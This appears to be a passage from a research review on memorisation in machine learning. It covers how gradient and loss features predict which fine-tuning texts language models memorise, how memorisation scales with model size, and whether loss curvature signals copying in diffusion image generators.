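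In the image experiments, learning an image quickly suggests that a network hasn't memorised it, but the gradient features show the reverse for text. On four of the six sources, between 39% and 78% of the memorised texts had a loss that fell unusually far after a single step, compared with other texts that started at a similar loss. A smaller group of memorised texts already had a very low loss, and the loss on the rest fell at an ordinary or slow rate. The length of training probably accounts for much of the reversal. An image classifier sees each image for 200 epochs, so it eventually fits even the ones it learns slowly, whereas a model that passes through its data once can reproduce only what it learns almost immediately.

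Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith also compared memorised texts with others that had about the same starting loss and the same drop in loss after one step. The memorised texts shared far more eight-token phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. Among quickly learned mathematics texts, the median number of matches was about 4,700 for the memorised ones and 35 for the others. A model fine-tuned on everything except one of these memorised texts would still be trained on most of its phrases. Excluding texts the base model could reproduce therefore doesn't account for what the model learns from other fine-tuning texts, and many of the remaining texts would probably have low counterfactual scores.

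The predictions are still useful. On web pages, the 1% of texts that the classifier ranked highest contained 95% of the texts that Pythia-1.4B later memorised, but on chatbot conversations the figure was only 7%. Removing the highest-ranked 10% of texts before fine-tuning a Qwen model cut the memorisation rate from 3.72% to 1.87% on code and from 0.039% to zero on web pages. Perplexity on new text from the same source rose by at most 1.6%.

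### Larger language models

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith fine-tuned five Qwen-2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion weights. The share of texts memorised grew as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.43 for code, 0.39 for conversations and 0.83 for web pages. These fits imply that the largest model memorises about 4 times as much of the code as the smallest does, and about 16 times as much of the web pages.

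When the 1% of texts that the classifier ranked highest were checked, precision (the share of checked texts that the model had memorised) rose with model size, while recall (the share of all memorised texts that were in that 1%) fell.

These trends have to fit together. Let m be the share of all texts that a model memorises. The number of memorised texts on the list is the same whether one computes it from precision or from recall, so

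precision × 1% = recall × m

Suppose a small model memorises 20,000 of a million texts, and 6,000 of them are on the list of 10,000. Precision is 60% and recall is 30%. If a large model memorises 80,000 and the list contains 8,000 of those, precision rises to 80% and recall falls to 10%. When the list's length is fixed, precision is proportional to recall times the number of texts memorised, so the recall and memorisation exponents should add up to the precision exponent. The published exponents fit this rule almost exactly. For web pages, the recall exponent of −0.06 and the memorisation exponent of 0.83 add up to the precision exponent, 0.77. The fall in recall was clear only for code. A fixed list also limits recall, since 10,000 places can hold at most an eighth of 80,000 texts. The researchers' explanation, that larger models memorise more, therefore accounts for most of the trend, though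 the classifier also separated the texts a little less well for the two largest models.

Larger models memorised most of the texts that smaller ones did, and others as well. The 14-billion-weight model reproduced 93% to 95% of the texts that the smallest one did. A classifier trained on the smallest model's results was therefore fairly good at predicting the largest model's results, with an AUROC of 0.965 on web pages, 0.909 on code and 0.734 on conversations.

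Lesci and colleagues found that a smaller model could help predict memorisation in a larger one. They compared Pythia models by their memorisation profiles, which record the average effect of training on each batch at every later step. The profile of the 12-billion-weight model correlated well with that of the 410-million-weight model, but less well with those of the 70- and 160-million-weight models, whose training was unstable. All the models trained on the same data in the same order, under the same kind of learning-rate schedule, so similar profiles are unsurprising. Correlation also does not capture differences in scale, and the effects were stronger and lasted longer in larger models.

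The language studies measure something different from the image experiments, which is why their results seem to conflict. In the image experiments, some pictures, such as the one labelled "plain", became less memorised as networks grew. The score for "plain" fell because larger networks recognised it without training on it. An extraction test can't detect such a change, because a text that a larger model predicts from general knowledge is still reproduced word for word and still counts as memorised. Only a test that subtracts how well a model predicts the text without training on it could exclude it.

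The closest evidence of a similar shift comes from Tiwari and colleagues. Larger OPT and Llama models had more extractable texts, and more that also passed the prior-aware test, but the share of extractable texts that passed the test generally fell with model size. So a larger share of what the bigger models reproduce is generally text they could have predicted without memorising it.

The averages don't conflict either, because average memorisation in image classifiers rises with model size until the networks fit their training data, and language models rarely fit theirs. None of these studies tracks the counterfactual score of individual texts from small models to large ones, so the "plain" picture could have language equivalents that nobody has measured.

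### Loss curvature in image generators

Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In training, the model receives a noisy version of a picture, and the loss measures how far its reconstruction is from the original. Some of these models reproduce their training pictures. Checking for this normally requires generating thousands of samples and comparing each with the training set.

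*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* tests whether input loss curvature can detect memorisation without sampling. The experiments used models trained on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures and on 128 or 10,240 photographs of faces, and measured copying in 10,000 generated pictures. A generated picture counts as a copy if it is much closer to its nearest training picture than to the second nearest. This rule can't detect copies of a picture that is in the training set twice, because the two distances are then equal.

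The average curvature over the training pictures rose along with the share of generated pictures that were copies. In classifiers, curvature falls once the network overfits, because cross-entropy flattens out. The squared error used here doesn't flatten out, so a classifier's curve can't be used to interpret a generator's.

The gap between average curvature on training pictures and on held-out ones opened at about the step where copying began to accelerate. This was a clearer sign than the rise in training curvature alone, which had started while the models were copying nothing. Held-out loss kept falling throughout and gave no warning. The researchers propose stopping the run when the relative gap gets too wide. On ImageNet, however, the gap peaked after about 100,000 steps, when most of the models were already copying heavily, so waiting for the peak would mean stopping too late.

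Curvature was much less informative about single pictures. When copying began, the copied pictures had higher curvature than the others. Later, when the model reproduced every training picture, a picture's curvature didn't predict how often it appeared.

For single pictures, the study therefore defines a counterfactual score, which is how much training on a picture changes the log-probability that the model generates it. It proves an upper bound on the related change in loss. The bound's main terms are the picture's curvature in a model trained without it, multiplied by the squared distance to the nearest other training picture, plus a constant that can grow with the number of training pictures. The constant weakens the bound, as it does in the curvature theorem for classifiers, and the study calls the bound "a plausibility argument".

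To test the idea, the researchers removed the ten most copied pictures together from training sets of 128 and 1,024 and retrained. They report that the retrained model's curvature at those pictures roughly followed the loss difference, the full model's loss minus the retrained model's. That difference is negative when the full model does better, so it falls as memorisation grows. Curvature therefore tended to fall as memorisation grew, although the proxy is supposed to rise. The experiment also tested only the most copied pictures, so it doesn't show whether curvature would distinguish them from pictures the model hardly memorised.
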